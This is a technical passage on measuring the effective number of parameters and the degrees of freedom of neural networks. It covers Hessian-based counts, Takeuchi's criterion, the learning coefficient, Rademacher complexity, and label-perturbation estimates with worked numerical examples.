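The Hessian is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss with respect to the weights. Each of its eigenvalues h gives the curvature in one direction: at a minimum, moving the weights a small distance t in that direction raises the loss by ½ht². Weight decay, the usual penalty for neural networks, adds ½α times the sum of squared weights to the loss. The curvature count is

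Σ h/(h + α),

with one term per weight. A term is close to 1 if the data hold the weights in place much more firmly than the penalty does, and close to 0 if the penalty dominates.

For a linear model with the loss ½Σ(yᵢ − ŷᵢ)², the Hessian is XᵀX whatever the labels are. The count then has the same formula as the ridge degrees of freedom, with α in place of λ.

For a nonlinear model, the connection to df takes more work. In 1992 John Moody, in *The Effective Number of Parameters*, derived a count that allows for the nonlinearity. Training stops where the slope of the penalised loss is zero, and the effect of changing one label follows from that:

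1. Let J be the table of slopes of each prediction with respect to each weight. Raising label i by a small amount δ changes the slope of the loss by −δ times row i of J.
2. The weights must move to make the slope zero again. They move by δU⁻¹ times row i of J, where U is the Hessian of the loss plus the penalty.
3. Prediction i therefore moves by δ times the ith diagonal entry of JU⁻¹Jᵀ.

Summing over the labels gives the count tr(JU⁻¹Jᵀ), which is the divergence in Stein's formula. Moody derived the same count without assuming normal noise, by expanding the errors to second order in the noise. He found that the expected gap between test and training error is approximately 2σ² tr(JU⁻¹Jᵀ)/n.

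Suppose a model has one weight w, predicts ŷ = w², and is fitted to one label y with α = 1. If y = 1.5, the penalised loss ½(1.5 − w²)² + ½w² is lowest at w = 1, so the prediction is 1. Near this label the prediction is y − ½, which rises one for one with the label, so Moody's count is 1. The Hessian of the unpenalised loss at w = 1 is 3, so the curvature count is 3/(3 + 1) = 0.75. Squaring the weight turns weight decay into a lasso penalty, which shifts the prediction without making it less sensitive to the label.

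The two counts agree when the predictions are linear in the weights, or when the model fits every label exactly. Moody's experiment shows that the difference also matters in a small network. He fitted a sum of three S-shaped curves to 50 noisy points from a function of the same form, and calculated the model's effective number of parameters from the average errors over ten training sets. His full count matched this number within experimental error at every strength of weight decay, while the count that treats the model as linear matched only when the decay was very strong.

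### The Bayesian reading

In the same conference volume, MacKay's *Bayesian Model Comparison and Backprop Nets* also arrived at Σ h/(h + α), by treating weight decay as a prior belief that each weight is normally distributed around zero with variance 1/α. Each term of the sum measures how far the data, rather than the prior, determine the weights in one direction. MacKay called Moody's count identical to his own, but in general this is true only of Moody's linear version. He also pointed out that Moody's argument assumes that test inputs fall exactly on the training inputs, which makes it unreliable for very flexible models. Like df, Moody's argument concerns fixed-input error.

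MacKay's longer paper, *Bayesian Interpolation*, uses the count γ = Σ h/(h + α) to estimate the noise variance as RSS/(n − γ), on the grounds that a fit typically absorbs one unit of noise for each well-determined parameter. This is consistent with the ridge example, which had 1.50 degrees of freedom but an expected drop in RSS of 1.92σ² on pure noise. If the true coefficients come from the prior, the penalty shrinks them too far, and this bias adds exactly 0.42σ² to the expected RSS, leaving a net drop of 1.50σ². On pure noise the true coefficients are zero, so there is no such bias, and MacKay's estimate of the variance would be slightly too low.

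### Takeuchi's criterion

Kei Takeuchi had proposed a different correction in 1976, and it needs a second matrix. Let H be the average Hessian of the loss per data point and C the average of the gradient of the loss multiplied by its own transpose, so that C measures how much individual data points pull on the weights. Takeuchi's information criterion estimates the gap between test and training loss as

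tr(H⁻¹C)/n,

where the loss is the negative log-likelihood. If the model contains the truth, H and C are equal, the trace is p, and the criterion reduces to Akaike's.

A regression with a single coefficient shows why curvature alone is not enough to measure flexibility. Half the inputs are ±1 and half are ±3, and the loss is ½(y − ŷ)², so H is the average of x², which is 5. If the noise variance is 1 everywhere, C is also 5 and the trace, C/H, is 1. If the variance is instead 0 at ±1 and 2 at ±3, its average is still 1, but C becomes ½ × 9 × 2 = 9 and the trace rises to 1.8, although the curvature is unchanged. The covariances between labels and predictions also add up to 1.8. For least squares with the right model, Takeuchi's trace therefore agrees with the covariance penalty even when the noise is uneven. When the model is wrong, the two differ because C then includes the misfit as well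 as the noise. The criterion includes the misfit deliberately, because it is meant to estimate error at new inputs.

The formula is hard to apply to neural networks because many eigenvalues of H are close to zero, which makes H⁻¹ very large in those directions. *On the interplay between noise and curvature* (2019) therefore discards all eigenvalues below a fixed fraction of the largest. In its experiments on small networks trained on images of 7 × 7 pixels, the trace followed the gap closely, and much better than the Hessian alone did. But both matrices were computed from test data, so the experiment is better evidence that the formula holds than that it can predict the gap without test data.

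The matrices are also very large. Naganuma, Suzuki and colleagues (2026) report in *Takeuchi's Information Criteria as a Generalization Measure for Deep Neural Networks* that the exact calculation needs about 200 terabytes of memory for ResNet-8, a small image classifier. For their larger networks, they used only the diagonal entries, which reduces the work of inverting H from order p³ to order p. Across more than 5,000 trained networks, the criterion was informative mainly in the neural tangent kernel regime, where a network is so wide that training barely changes its internal features and it behaves almost like a linear model.

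### Curvature in large networks

Maddox, Benton and Wilson (2020) brought MacKay's count back to prominence in *Rethinking Parameter Counting in Deep Models*, calling it effective dimensionality. They avoid most of the computation by calculating only the largest eigenvalues, for example 100 for the image classifier ResNet-18, since the rest contribute little.

In one of their experiments, a low count meant that most directions in weight space had no effect on the classifier. They trained a network with 2,181 weights to classify two-dimensional points. Moving the weights by about 10 in a random mixture of the 500 flattest directions left every classification unchanged, while moving them by only 0.1 in the three steepest directions visibly shifted the boundary between the classes.

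Among networks with almost no training loss, the curvature count also tended to follow the test loss, which df cannot do because it equals n for every interpolating model. The two can differ because the count may use an α that is not the penalty used in training. With three data points and the eigenvalues 100, 10 and 1 from the ridge example, least squares interpolates the labels and has 3 degrees of freedom. The curvature count with α = 10 is 1.5, which is the df of a ridge regression with a penalty of 10, not of the least-squares fit. When α is not the training penalty, the count describes the shape of the loss around the solution, and the optimism theorem does not justify multiplying it by 2σ²/n.

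### Rewriting the network

Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017) raise the strongest objection to curvature counts in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*. Many networks use rectified linear units (ReLUs), which pass on positive numbers unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. Multiplying the weights going into such a unit by 10 and dividing the weights coming out by 10 leaves every prediction the same but changes the Hessian.

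If a network predicts w₂ × max(0, w₁x), fits its training labels exactly, and has positive training inputs whose squares sum to 1, the Hessian of ½Σ(yᵢ − ŷᵢ)² has eigenvalues 0 and w₁² + w₂².

| w₁ | w₂ | Prediction at x = 1 | Larger eigenvalue | Curvature count, α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0.67 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 1 | 100.01 | 0.99 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 1 | 10,000 | 1.00 |

Dinh and colleagues prove that, for ReLU networks with one hidden layer, rescaling can make the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian arbitrarily large at any minimum where the Hessian is not zero. They conclude that flatness, in most of its definitions, can't by itself explain why a network predicts well. Rescaling doesn't affect degrees of freedom, because it changes neither the labels nor the predictions.

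Maddox and colleagues accept the point and compare only networks with the same parameterisation. There is a better defence for networks trained with weight decay. With the product w₁w₂ fixed at 1, the penalty is lowest when the two weights are equal, so the second and third rows of the table are not minima of the penalised loss, which are the minima Moody and MacKay had in mind. This defence does not apply to networks trained without weight decay or stopped early.

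Others have tried to make the measures insensitive to rescaling. *A Reparameterization-Invariant Flatness Measure for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) multiplies the curvature by the squared size of the weights. In the example, the curvature with respect to w₁ is w₂², and multiplying it by w₁² gives 1 in every row. Rescaling a whole layer leaves this measure unchanged, but *Why flatness does and does not correlate with generalization* (2021) points out that rescaling individual neurons can still change such measures.

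Kristiadi, Dangel and Hennig (2023), in *The Geometry of Neural Nets' Parameter Spaces Under Reparametrization*, argue that the problem comes from failing to convert distances in weight space as well. If G is the matrix that defines distance, the eigenvalues of G⁻¹H do not depend on the coordinates. *On the curvature of the loss landscape* (2023) similarly objects that Dinh and colleagues compare two parameterisations against a single reference space. MacKay (1992) had in effect already accounted for this by measuring curvature in coordinates where the penalty is equally steep in every direction. Suppose a coefficient has curvature h = 10 and penalty α = 10, which gives a count of h/(h + α) = 0.5. Measuring the coefficient in a unit 100 times larger makes its value 100 times smaller and multiplies h by 10,000. The count stays at 0.5 if the penalty is converted too, but rises to 0.9999 if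 α is still 10.

This solves the problem of units but not the ReLU example, where the weights move to a different point in the same coordinates. Kristiadi and colleagues leave that case to future work.

### The learning coefficient

The zero eigenvalue in the ReLU example is typical of neural networks, and it breaks the assumptions behind Akaike's and Takeuchi's criteria. Singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed, handles such models by measuring volume instead of curvature. Let V(ε) be the volume of weights with an expected loss (the loss averaged over the data source) within ε of the minimum. As ε shrinks,

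V(ε) ≈ c ε^ℓ (log 1/ε)^(m−1),

where c is a constant, m is a whole number, and ℓ is the learning coefficient.

If the loss is a quadratic bowl in p dimensions, its radius at height ε is proportional to √ε, so V is proportional to ε^(p/2) and 2ℓ = p. Twice the learning coefficient is therefore a kind of parameter count. A single weight with the loss w⁴ has ℓ = ¼ and counts as half a parameter. The two weights of the ReLU example count as one, because the minima form a curve, w₁w₂ = 1, and only the width of the valley around it shrinks with ε. A smooth change of coordinates multiplies small volumes by a bounded factor and does not change the exponent, so rescaling the weights does not change the learning coefficient. Dinh and colleagues also showed that the region of nearly constant loss around a ReLU minimum has infinite volume. The local learning coefficient, which *Understanding AI from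 the Inside* (2026) describes as a measure of effective local complexity, avoids this problem by measuring volume only near a given solution.

Exact values of the learning coefficient ℓ are hard to obtain. *Singular leaning coefficients and efficiency in learning theory* (2025) covers deep linear networks and three-layer ReLU networks. *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (Kurumadani, 2026) gives an upper bound for smooth activation functions. For example, suppose a network has one input, one output and ten hidden units with the swish activation x/(1 + e⁻ˣ), and the true function is zero. The network has 20 weights, but its parameter count 2ℓ is at most 3.5. This bound is calculated from the ten input weights. The first unit of the count uses one weight, the second two and the third four. The fourth needs six, so the remaining three weights add only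 half a unit. With several inputs, the bound can be loose.

For language models, researchers have only estimates of the coefficient ℓ. In *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025) prove that one can transmit n data points by first describing a model and then the data, with an extra length of about ℓ log n. The classical result for a model without degenerate directions has p/2 in place of ℓ. They then compressed the Pythia language models, which have up to 6.9 billion parameters. Models with a higher estimated coefficient could not be compressed as far, and when the weights were stored in fewer bits, the relationship was close to linear over much of training. This is an independent but limited check on the estimates, because nobody knows the true coefficients of such models.

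The learning coefficient also measures something different from df. It depends on the model, the true data distribution and the parameters that training reached, and it describes the limit of large samples. Regularisation that changes how strongly predictions follow the labels changes df directly, but it affects the learning coefficient only if it leads to a different solution.

### Capacity of a class

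Capacity measures describe a whole class of functions, such as all those a network could represent with some setting of its weights, whereas curvature counts describe one fitted model. The VC dimension, one such capacity measure, often grows with the number of parameters. For linear yes/no rules with p inputs and an intercept, it is p + 1. But the rules that answer yes when sin(ωx) is positive have only one parameter, ω, and an infinite VC dimension, because for any number of suitably spaced points, some value of ω matches any given labels.

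Rademacher complexity measures how well the class can match random labels on particular inputs. Flip a fair coin for each of n inputs to get signs sᵢ = ±1, find the function in the class that agrees with them best, and average over the coin flips:

R = E[max over f of (1/n) Σᵢ sᵢ f(xᵢ)].

For a nonempty class of functions with values between −1 and 1, R lies between 0 and 1, and R = 1 means that the class can match every pattern of signs.

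The covariance definition connects R to df in a few lines.

1. Use the random signs as training labels. They have mean 0 and variance 1.
2. Because the mean is zero, Cov(yᵢ, ŷᵢ) is the average of sᵢŷᵢ, and df is the average of Σ sᵢŷᵢ.
3. For each set of signs, the fitted model is one member of the class, so Σ sᵢŷᵢ cannot exceed the largest value that any member reaches.
4. Averaging over the signs and dividing by n gives df/n ≤ R.

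This holds for any fitting procedure on random ±1 labels, provided the class contains every model the procedure can produce. The inequality gives a bound in only one direction, and the gap between its two sides can be wide. For example, three procedures that each predict a single constant for 100 random signs all choose from the class of constants between −1 and 1, which has R = 0.080.

| Procedure | df | df/n |
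|---|---|---|
| Always predict 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Predict the average label | 1 | 0.010 |
| Predict the more common label | 7.96 | 0.080 |

The last procedure reaches the bound because it always picks the member of the class that agrees best with the labels. The class is the same in all three rows, so any capacity measure has the same value for every procedure. Patil and colleagues make the same point with least squares and heavily penalised ridge regression, which fit the same class of linear models.

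### Fitting random labels

The inequality also means that training a network on random labels and measuring how well it fits them gives a lower limit for the Rademacher complexity of its class. Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues ran a similar experiment in *Understanding Deep Learning Requires Rethinking Generalization* (2017), using CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 training photographs in ten classes. When they replaced the labels with random ones, standard image classifiers still reached zero training error, though they necessarily did no better than guessing on test images. The same networks predicted well when trained on the true labels.

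A model class that can fit random labels has a Rademacher complexity near its maximum, so the resulting bound on test error is too loose to be informative. Degrees of freedom are no more informative here, because a regression network that interpolates has the same df whether the labels are true or random.

In *Deep Double Descent* (2019), Preetum Nakkiran and colleagues turned the idea into a measure of a training procedure, its effective model complexity. This is the largest number of training points on which the procedure reaches, on average, a training error close to zero. Unlike the VC dimension, it depends on the optimiser, the length of training and the data distribution. For least squares with p coefficients and noisy labels, it is p, the same as df once there are at least p points. For labels that lie exactly on a linear function, it is infinite because the model fits any number of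 points, whereas df does not depend on the true means. Nakkiran and colleagues proposed that double descent peaks where this complexity is about equal to the number of training points. The measure needs a cut-off for "close to zero", and they wrote that they had no principled way to choose theirs.

In *Just How Flexible Are Neural Networks in Practice?* (2024), Ravid Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues measured how many data points a network can fit when trained. They trained a network on a small sample, then retrained it from fresh weights on larger and larger samples until it could no longer fit every point. Standard training usually failed at far fewer points than the network had parameters. Weights that fit at least one point per parameter may exist, as is commonly believed, but training does not find them. Convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across an image, fitted more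 points per parameter than fully connected networks and transformers, even on random labels. Stochastic gradient descent, which many researchers expect to act as a regulariser, fitted more points than gradient descent on the full data set.

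## Estimating degrees of freedom for neural networks

Fitting random labels shows how many labels a network can fit, whereas its degrees of freedom depend on how strongly its predictions respond to the labels in its training set. An analyst can add up terms from the eigenvalues for ridge regression or count non-zero coefficients for the lasso, but no formula gives a network's degrees of freedom. The analyst has to change the labels, retrain the network and measure how far its predictions move, or do something equivalent.

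### Why there is no formula

Gradient descent, the basic way to train a network, starts from random weights and repeatedly moves them a small step down the slope of the loss. Take the loss ½Σ(yᵢ − ŷᵢ)² and a step size η. Let u(t) be the amount by which the weights after t steps would change per unit change in label i. The starting weights do not depend on the labels, so u(0) = 0. Differentiating one step of training gives

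u(t + 1) = u(t) − ηH(t)u(t) + ηJᵢ(t),

where H(t) is the Hessian after t steps and Jᵢ(t) lists the slopes of prediction i with respect to each weight. After the last step, T, multiplying Jᵢ(T) by u(T) entry by entry and adding up gives the sensitivity ∂ŷᵢ/∂yᵢ.

In a linear model H and Jᵢ never change, so a direction with eigenvalue e contributes 1 − (1 − ηe)^T degrees of freedom after T steps. With the eigenvalues 100, 10 and 1 from the ridge example and η = 0.01, training uses 1.75 degrees of freedom after ten steps and 2.63 after a hundred, and the total approaches 3 as training continues. In a network H and Jᵢ change at every step because the weights change, and the weights depend on all the labels, so we have to follow the whole run to find the final sensitivity. Moody's count depends only on the end point, but it assumes that training has reached a minimum, and it requires inverting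 a matrix with a row and a column for every weight.

Training is also random, because the starting weights and the order in which the network processes the data vary from run to run. Two runs on identical labels therefore give different predictions, which makes df harder to measure but doesn't change its definition. A random seed is a number that fixes these choices. Because the seed is independent of the labels, df is the average, over all seeds, of the df with the seed held fixed.

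Many networks are classifiers, whose labels are discrete and cannot change by small amounts. In regression, converting df into optimism also requires the noise variance σ², but the residuals of a network that fits its labels almost exactly provide almost no information about σ².

### Perturbing every label at once

Ramani, Blu and Unser (2008), in *Monte-Carlo Sure*, showed how to estimate the divergence of any procedure from one extra run. They worked on removing noise from images, where the noisy pixels play the part of the labels and the cleaned image that of the predictions. The recipe is the same for any fitting procedure:

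1. Fit the procedure to the labels and record the predictions ŷᵢ.
2. Draw a random number bᵢ for each label, with mean 0 and variance 1.
3. Change each label to yᵢ + εbᵢ, where ε is small, and refit to get new predictions ŷᵢ′.
4. Calculate (1/ε) Σᵢ bᵢ(ŷᵢ′ − ŷᵢ).

For a linear smoother, the change in prediction i divided by ε is Σⱼ Sᵢⱼbⱼ, so step 4 gives the double sum of Sᵢⱼbᵢbⱼ. The average of bᵢbⱼ is 1 when i = j and 0 otherwise, so the double sum averages to the sum of the diagonal entries, tr(S). For a nonlinear procedure, the partial derivatives replace the Sᵢⱼ as ε shrinks. The theorem requires the procedure to have a second-order Taylor expansion, but *Monte-Carlo Sure* also gives a weaker version for procedures without one. *Training Deep Learning Based Denoisers without Ground Truth Data* (2018) uses the theorem to train networks.

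The off-diagonal terms cancel only on average, so a single draw is noisy. For the straight line through ten equally spaced points, which has exactly 2 degrees of freedom, one draw of normal bᵢ gives an estimate with a standard deviation of 2. Choosing each bᵢ as +1 or −1 by a coin flip lowers it to 1.75, which is still too large to be useful. Nudging the ten labels one at a time is better here because it gives the exact answer in eleven fits. But for least squares with p coefficients and normal bᵢ, the standard deviation is √(2p), which is 100% of df at p = 2 and only 2% at p = 5,000. *From Denoising to Compressed Sensing* (2014), which worked with images of many thousands of pixels, used a single draw in every simulation that lacked an explicit formula.

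In image denoising, the extra run takes little compute because it only requires passing a slightly different image through a trained network, to measure how the cleaned image responds to changes in the noisy one. The degrees of freedom of training measure how predictions respond to changes in the training labels, so the extra run means training the network a second time.

### Step size and random seeds

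The theorem holds in the limit as ε goes to zero, but on a computer ε cannot be too small. 32-bit numbers carry about seven significant digits. With ε = 10⁻⁵, the two sets of predictions may agree in the first four or five, so rounding leaves few accurate digits in their difference. *Noise2Score* (2021) criticizes the method for adding settings on which the results critically depend. *GSURE-Based Diffusion Model Training with Corrupted Data* (2023) avoids the subtraction by having software calculate the derivative in the direction b.

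Jumps cause a different problem. Take the procedure that predicts 1 if its single label is positive and 0 otherwise, with a true mean of 0 and σ = 1, so that df is 0.40. The perturbation method gives the following results over many data sets:

| ε | Data sets in which the prediction changes | Average estimate | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.3% | 0.40 | 8.0 |
| 0.1 | 3.2% | 0.40 | 2.5 |
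| 0.5 | 15% | 0.36 | 1.0 |

At ε = 0.01 the estimate is right on average, but an analyst with one data set will almost certainly get zero, and the rare nonzero estimates average about 125. Larger steps add some bias but cross the jump more often, which is a good reason for the large steps in Ye's method.

Networks made of ReLUs have this problem in a mild form. Their predictions have only kinks, but the slope of the loss, which training follows, jumps at each kink. A tiny change in a label can therefore send the weights in a slightly different direction from some step onwards. Smooth S-shaped units avoid these jumps. *Degrees of Freedom in Deep Neural Networks* (Gao and Jojic, 2016) sketches a proof that the predictions of a network of such units are smooth functions of the training labels after any number of gradient steps.

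Seeds matter even more. Suppose each prediction has a standard deviation of 0.01 from one seed to the next, and the analyst uses different seeds for the two training runs on 1,000 points. The seeds alone give the estimate a standard deviation of 4.5 at ε = 0.1 and about 45,000 at ε = 10⁻⁵. Gao and Jojic gave both runs the same starting weights, the same mini-batches (small groups of data points processed together) and the same dropout (the random switching-off of units during training). They found that, with these precautions, one perturbed copy of the data was enough.

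Training can still be unstable when runs share a seed. If the Hessian has a negative eigenvalue h at some stage of training, the factor 1 − ηh in the recursion exceeds 1, and the effect of a small nudge to the labels grows with each step. The estimate from one data set can then be much larger than the effect of a realistic change in the labels.

### Differentiating through training

Running the recursion for u(t) alongside training for every label gives the sensitivities without label perturbations or random draws. Gao and Jojic derived a version for stochastic gradient descent. It gave the same degrees of freedom as the perturbation method, but they judged it impractical because it requires storing one number for every pair of a weight and a label. One of their networks had three hidden layers of 300 units and learned to recognise handwritten digits from 50,000 images in ten classes. It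 has 419,110 weights, and each image counts as nine labels, one for every class but the last, so these numbers would take about 750 gigabytes at four bytes each.

A compromise is to follow a single random direction b. Replacing Jᵢ(t) in the recursion with Σᵢ bᵢJᵢ(t) gives the change in the weights when all the labels move along b. Storing this change takes no more memory than storing the weights. The result matches what the perturbation method would give with an infinitely small ε, including the random error from b.

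### Flipping labels

Gao and Jojic treat a binary label as a continuous number and change it slightly, for example from 1 to 0.99999. The usual loss functions accept such values. Zhou and Landsittel (2026), in *Measuring Neural Network Complexity via Effective Degrees of Freedom*, instead flip labels from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0. For each of the n data points, the simpler of their two algorithms flips that point's label alone, retrains the network, and divides the change in the point's prediction by the change in its label (+1 or −1). The sum of the n ratios estimates GDF.

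When labels are 0 or 1, the covariance between label i and its prediction is the label's variance, μᵢ(1 − μᵢ), times the average change in the prediction when the label is flipped from 0 to 1. The sum of the ratios of prediction change to label change, averaged over data sets, is therefore exactly the sum of the covariances, each divided by the variance of its label, with no need to approximate a derivative.

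Their faster algorithm flips k labels at a time and retrains the network after each batch until every label has been flipped. It repeats this pass through the data N times and then, as in Ye's method, fits a line to each point's predictions against its labels. The batches have to be small because flipping many labels at once destroys the signal in the data. Hauenstein and colleagues had found such estimates unstable and inconsistently sensitive to the number of flips, but Zhou and Landsittel's estimates agreed closely for batches of 1 to 20 out of 200 labels.

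The methods differ enormously in cost:

| Method | Training runs | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Nudge or flip each label separately | n + 1 | Too slow for large data sets |
| Perturb all labels together, once | 2 | Noisy when df is small |
| Ye's regression, as Elder ran it | 50 | Cost; bias from large nudges |
| Flip k labels at a time, N rounds | N × n/k | Batches of flips weaken the signal |
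| Differentiate through training | 1 | One stored number per weight and label |
| Ten-fold cross-validation | 10 | Estimates new-input error, not df |

Zhou and Landsittel repeated the single-flip method 100 times on each data set to average out the randomness of training, so a data set with 200 labels took 20,000 fits. They simulated 100 data sets, which brought the total for one setting of one small network to 2 million fits. Flipping 20 labels at a time reduced the total to 100,000, the same as ten-fold cross-validation with the same repetitions.

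### Gao and Jojic's estimates

For a classifier with k classes, Gao and Jojic write each label as a list of numbers, with 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. They define degrees of freedom (df) as the sum, over all points and k − 1 classes, of the derivative of each predicted probability with respect to the matching entry in the label. Adding 2df to the total training deviance gives a version of AIC with df in place of the parameter count.

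This df is a first-order approximation to the covariance penalty. For logistic regression the derivatives add up to exactly the number of coefficients, so for Efron's transplant regression the method would underestimate the penalty by about a quarter, as AIC does. The approximation can be just as rough for a network.

"Degrees of Freedom in Deep Neural Networks" estimates the degrees of freedom of networks with one to four hidden layers of sigmoid units, using 5,000 artificial points in four classes, images of handwritten digits, and the CIFAR-10 photographs. Before the main training, each network learned to reconstruct its inputs without labels. On the artificial data, the degrees of freedom were roughly a hundredth of the number of weights, and deeper networks had fewer degrees of freedom than shallower ones with the same number of weights. The pattern was the same for the digits and photographs.

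A shortage of labels only partly explains these low values. The largest network for the artificial data had 33,804 weights, and the labels consisted of 15,000 numbers. A network that reproduced all of them would have 15,000 degrees of freedom, almost half the number of weights. The trained networks had far fewer because their outputs followed the labels much less closely.

The effect of depth is harder to interpret. Gao and Jojic describe it as regularisation by depth, but deep networks of S-shaped units are hard to train, so the deeper ones may have moved less from their initial weights, which did not depend on the labels. Weight decay had a very strong effect on df in all three data sets. Dropout had little effect on the artificial data but a larger one on the photographs.

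#### The XOR network

Gao and Jojic's best-known example is a network with two hidden units and nine weights, which can learn the exclusive-or function (XOR). XOR is 1 when exactly one of two yes/no inputs is 1. They found that every network they trained on it had 4 degrees of freedom. They attribute the low number to the symmetry between the two hidden units and a tendency of the weights to stay close to one another during training.

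A simpler explanation is that two yes/no inputs have only four combinations, so a network can make only four different predictions. If the network is flexible enough to predict the average label for each combination, and a combination appears m times in the data, each of its labels has a weight of 1/m in its own prediction. These weights add up to 1 for each combination and to 4 for the whole data set, which gives 4 degrees of freedom. A table with four entries would also have 4, and so would a network with a million parameters. Gao and Jojic tried networks with different structures, and all of them had 4 degrees of freedom, which is hard to explain by the symmetries of one particular structure.

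#### Model selection

Gao and Jojic also checked whether their criterion ranks networks in the same order as five-fold cross-validation. They used Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones.

| Data | Training deviance + 2df | AIC (training deviance + 2p) |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial | 0.987 | −0.671 |
| Handwritten digits | 0.985 | −0.947 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.994 | −0.782 |

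On all three data sets the criterion chose the same network as cross-validation, using two training runs per network instead of five. AIC failed because its penalty was much larger than the training deviance. The largest digit network had about 2 million weights and therefore a penalty of about 4 million, while a model that gave every digit a probability of one tenth would have a total training deviance of 230,000. AIC therefore ranked the networks mostly by size, favoring the smaller ones, although the larger ones predicted better.

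The high correlations are weaker evidence for df than they look. If df is small enough, the criterion nearly equals the training deviance, which might have ranked these networks equally well on its own. Gao and Jojic do not report that comparison.

### More degrees of freedom than weights

Zhou and Landsittel studied much smaller networks, with one hidden layer and a yes/no outcome. Their main simulations used 200 pure-noise labels, each 1 with probability 0.3 regardless of the inputs. The table gives their GDF estimates for networks with ten hidden units at three strengths of weight decay, λ. The column of distinct inputs follows from the design.

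| Inputs | Weights | Distinct inputs | λ = 0.01 | λ = 0.05 | λ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 yes/no | 41 | 4 | 3.7 | 3.2 | 2.7 |
| 4 yes/no | 61 | 16 | 15.1 | 11.2 | 6.5 |
| 8 yes/no | 101 | about 139 | 124.2 | 94.2 | 59.3 |
| 2 continuous | 41 | 200 | 39.1 | 12.1 | 6.6 |
| 4 continuous | 61 | 200 | 100.0 | 66.1 | 39.1 |
| 8 continuous | 101 | 200 | 178.4 | 143.3 | 116.4 |

The rows with two and four yes/no inputs support the simpler explanation of the XOR result. With weak weight decay, GDF is close to the number of distinct input combinations and depends little on the number of weights. With two yes/no inputs, it was 3.7 for networks with 9, 21 and 41 weights.

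In the last row, GDF is above the number of weights even with the strongest weight decay. This does not contradict Kaufman and Rosset's proof that a restricted model cannot have more than p degrees of freedom, because the proof concerns least squares within a convex set of linear predictions, and the predictions a network can make form a curved surface. For example, suppose a model with one parameter θ predicts cos θ for one label and sin θ for another. Least squares then picks the point on a circle of radius 1 nearest to the two labels. If the labels are close to 0.5 and 0, raising the second label by 0.1 turns the nearest point by about 0.2 radians, so the second prediction rises by about 0.2. The model therefore has about 2 degrees of freedom, although it has only one parameter.

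Yes/no labels make it even easier for a network's degrees of freedom to exceed its parameter count, because the network only has to push its output far enough to the correct side. A model with a single constant used 7.96 degrees of freedom to predict the more common of 100 random signs. The network with eight continuous inputs and λ = 0.01 removed about 90% of the deviance of pure-noise labels, so it had nearly memorised them. A model that memorises every label has 200 degrees of freedom, which is the maximum here. Each label has a variance of 0.21, so the network's GDF of 178 corresponds to a fixed-input optimism of 2 × 0.21 × 178/200, or about 0.37 in squared error, compared with 0.42 for the memorising model.

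Zhou and Landsittel compare GDF with an effective number of parameters from cross-validation, defined as the log-likelihood of the training labels minus the cross-validated log-likelihood. In the same setting, this number was 404 with a standard error of 57, while the standard error of GDF was about 1. They recommend GDF because it is more stable and does not assume a correct likelihood. But the two numbers measure different things. A network that has memorised noise makes confident mistakes on new cases, and these can increase the deviance without limit. Twice the cross-validation number is by definition the gap between training and cross-validated deviance, so an analyst who added only twice the GDF to the training deviance would correct for less than half of that gap.

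GDF also depended on how the labels were generated. With 1,000 points, ten continuous inputs, ten hidden units and λ = 0.01, GDF was about 102 higher when the labels came from a network of the same form than when they were coin flips. Zhou and Landsittel reset the random seed before every fit, so both fitted networks started from the same weights.

Their real example is a study of 189 births, where the network predicts low birth weight from up to eight variables about the mother. With all eight variables, ten hidden units and λ = 0.01, GDF was 125, and the network did far worse in cross-validation than a constant prediction. The best subset contained only the mother's weight and her history of premature labour. Its GDF was 9.3, close to the cross-validation estimate of 8.8. This GDF treats the two variables as given, although cross-validation picked them from all possible subsets using the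 same labels. It leaves out the degrees of freedom used in that search, so the GDF of the whole procedure is probably higher.

Gao and Jojic found about one degree of freedom for every hundred weights, while Zhou and Landsittel found almost two for each weight. Gao and Jojic trained their networks on thousands of data points with a real pattern, in a way that kept the networks from fitting the data closely. Zhou and Landsittel used a few noisy points that their networks could fit almost exactly.

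### Estimates with a known truth

Degrees of freedom (df) are much easier to estimate in a simulation, where the researcher knows the true means and σ². Zhang and Wang (2022), in *Deep Learning meets Nonparametric Regression*, used simulations to estimate df for parallel networks, which add up the outputs of many small ReLU networks. They found that the obvious estimate is too noisy when df is small. This estimate is the total error on fresh labels drawn at the training inputs, minus the total training error, all divided by 2σ². Even for a procedure that always predicts the true means, and so has zero degrees of freedom, the estimate from one data set has a standard deviation of √n, which is 16 for 256 points and about 32 for 1,000.

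They replaced the fresh labels with the true means and added terms that cancel most of the noise. Their formula has four terms, but multiplying them out leaves

df estimate = (1/σ²) Σᵢ (yᵢ − μᵢ)(ŷᵢ − m),

where m is the average of the true function. This is the covariance definition applied to a single data set, with the known noise in place of an average over imagined labels. A procedure that always predicts m gets exactly zero.

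With weight decay close to zero, Zhang and Wang's networks had only about 30 degrees of freedom when trained on 256 points and 80 when trained on 1,000. Each network contained 500 or 2,000 smaller networks, so it had fewer degrees of freedom than subnetworks and far fewer than weights. The estimates dropped slightly as weight decay fell towards zero. In contrast, trend filtering, a related method that fits piecewise polynomials, reproduced every noisy label when Zhang and Wang removed its penalty.

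Zhang and Wang suggest that the optimiser may have stopped at a local minimum that predicts well, or that the result is related to double descent. Only the first explanation is plausible, because a network that interpolated the 256 points would have 256 degrees of freedom, so these networks cannot have fitted their labels exactly. For small λ, Zhang and Wang also smoothed their estimates with isotonic regression, which fits a monotonic curve. This assumes that the degrees of freedom fall as the penalty rises, which is not always true for the lasso.

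### Large networks and language models

Grant and Wu (2022), in *Predicting Generalization with Degrees of Freedom in Neural Networks*, proposed a measure modelled on GDF that takes less computation to estimate. It depends on the entire training pipeline, and they report that it correlates with how well networks predict in the double-descent regime. If the measure tracks test error among interpolating networks, it must differ from the classical df, which equals n for all of them.

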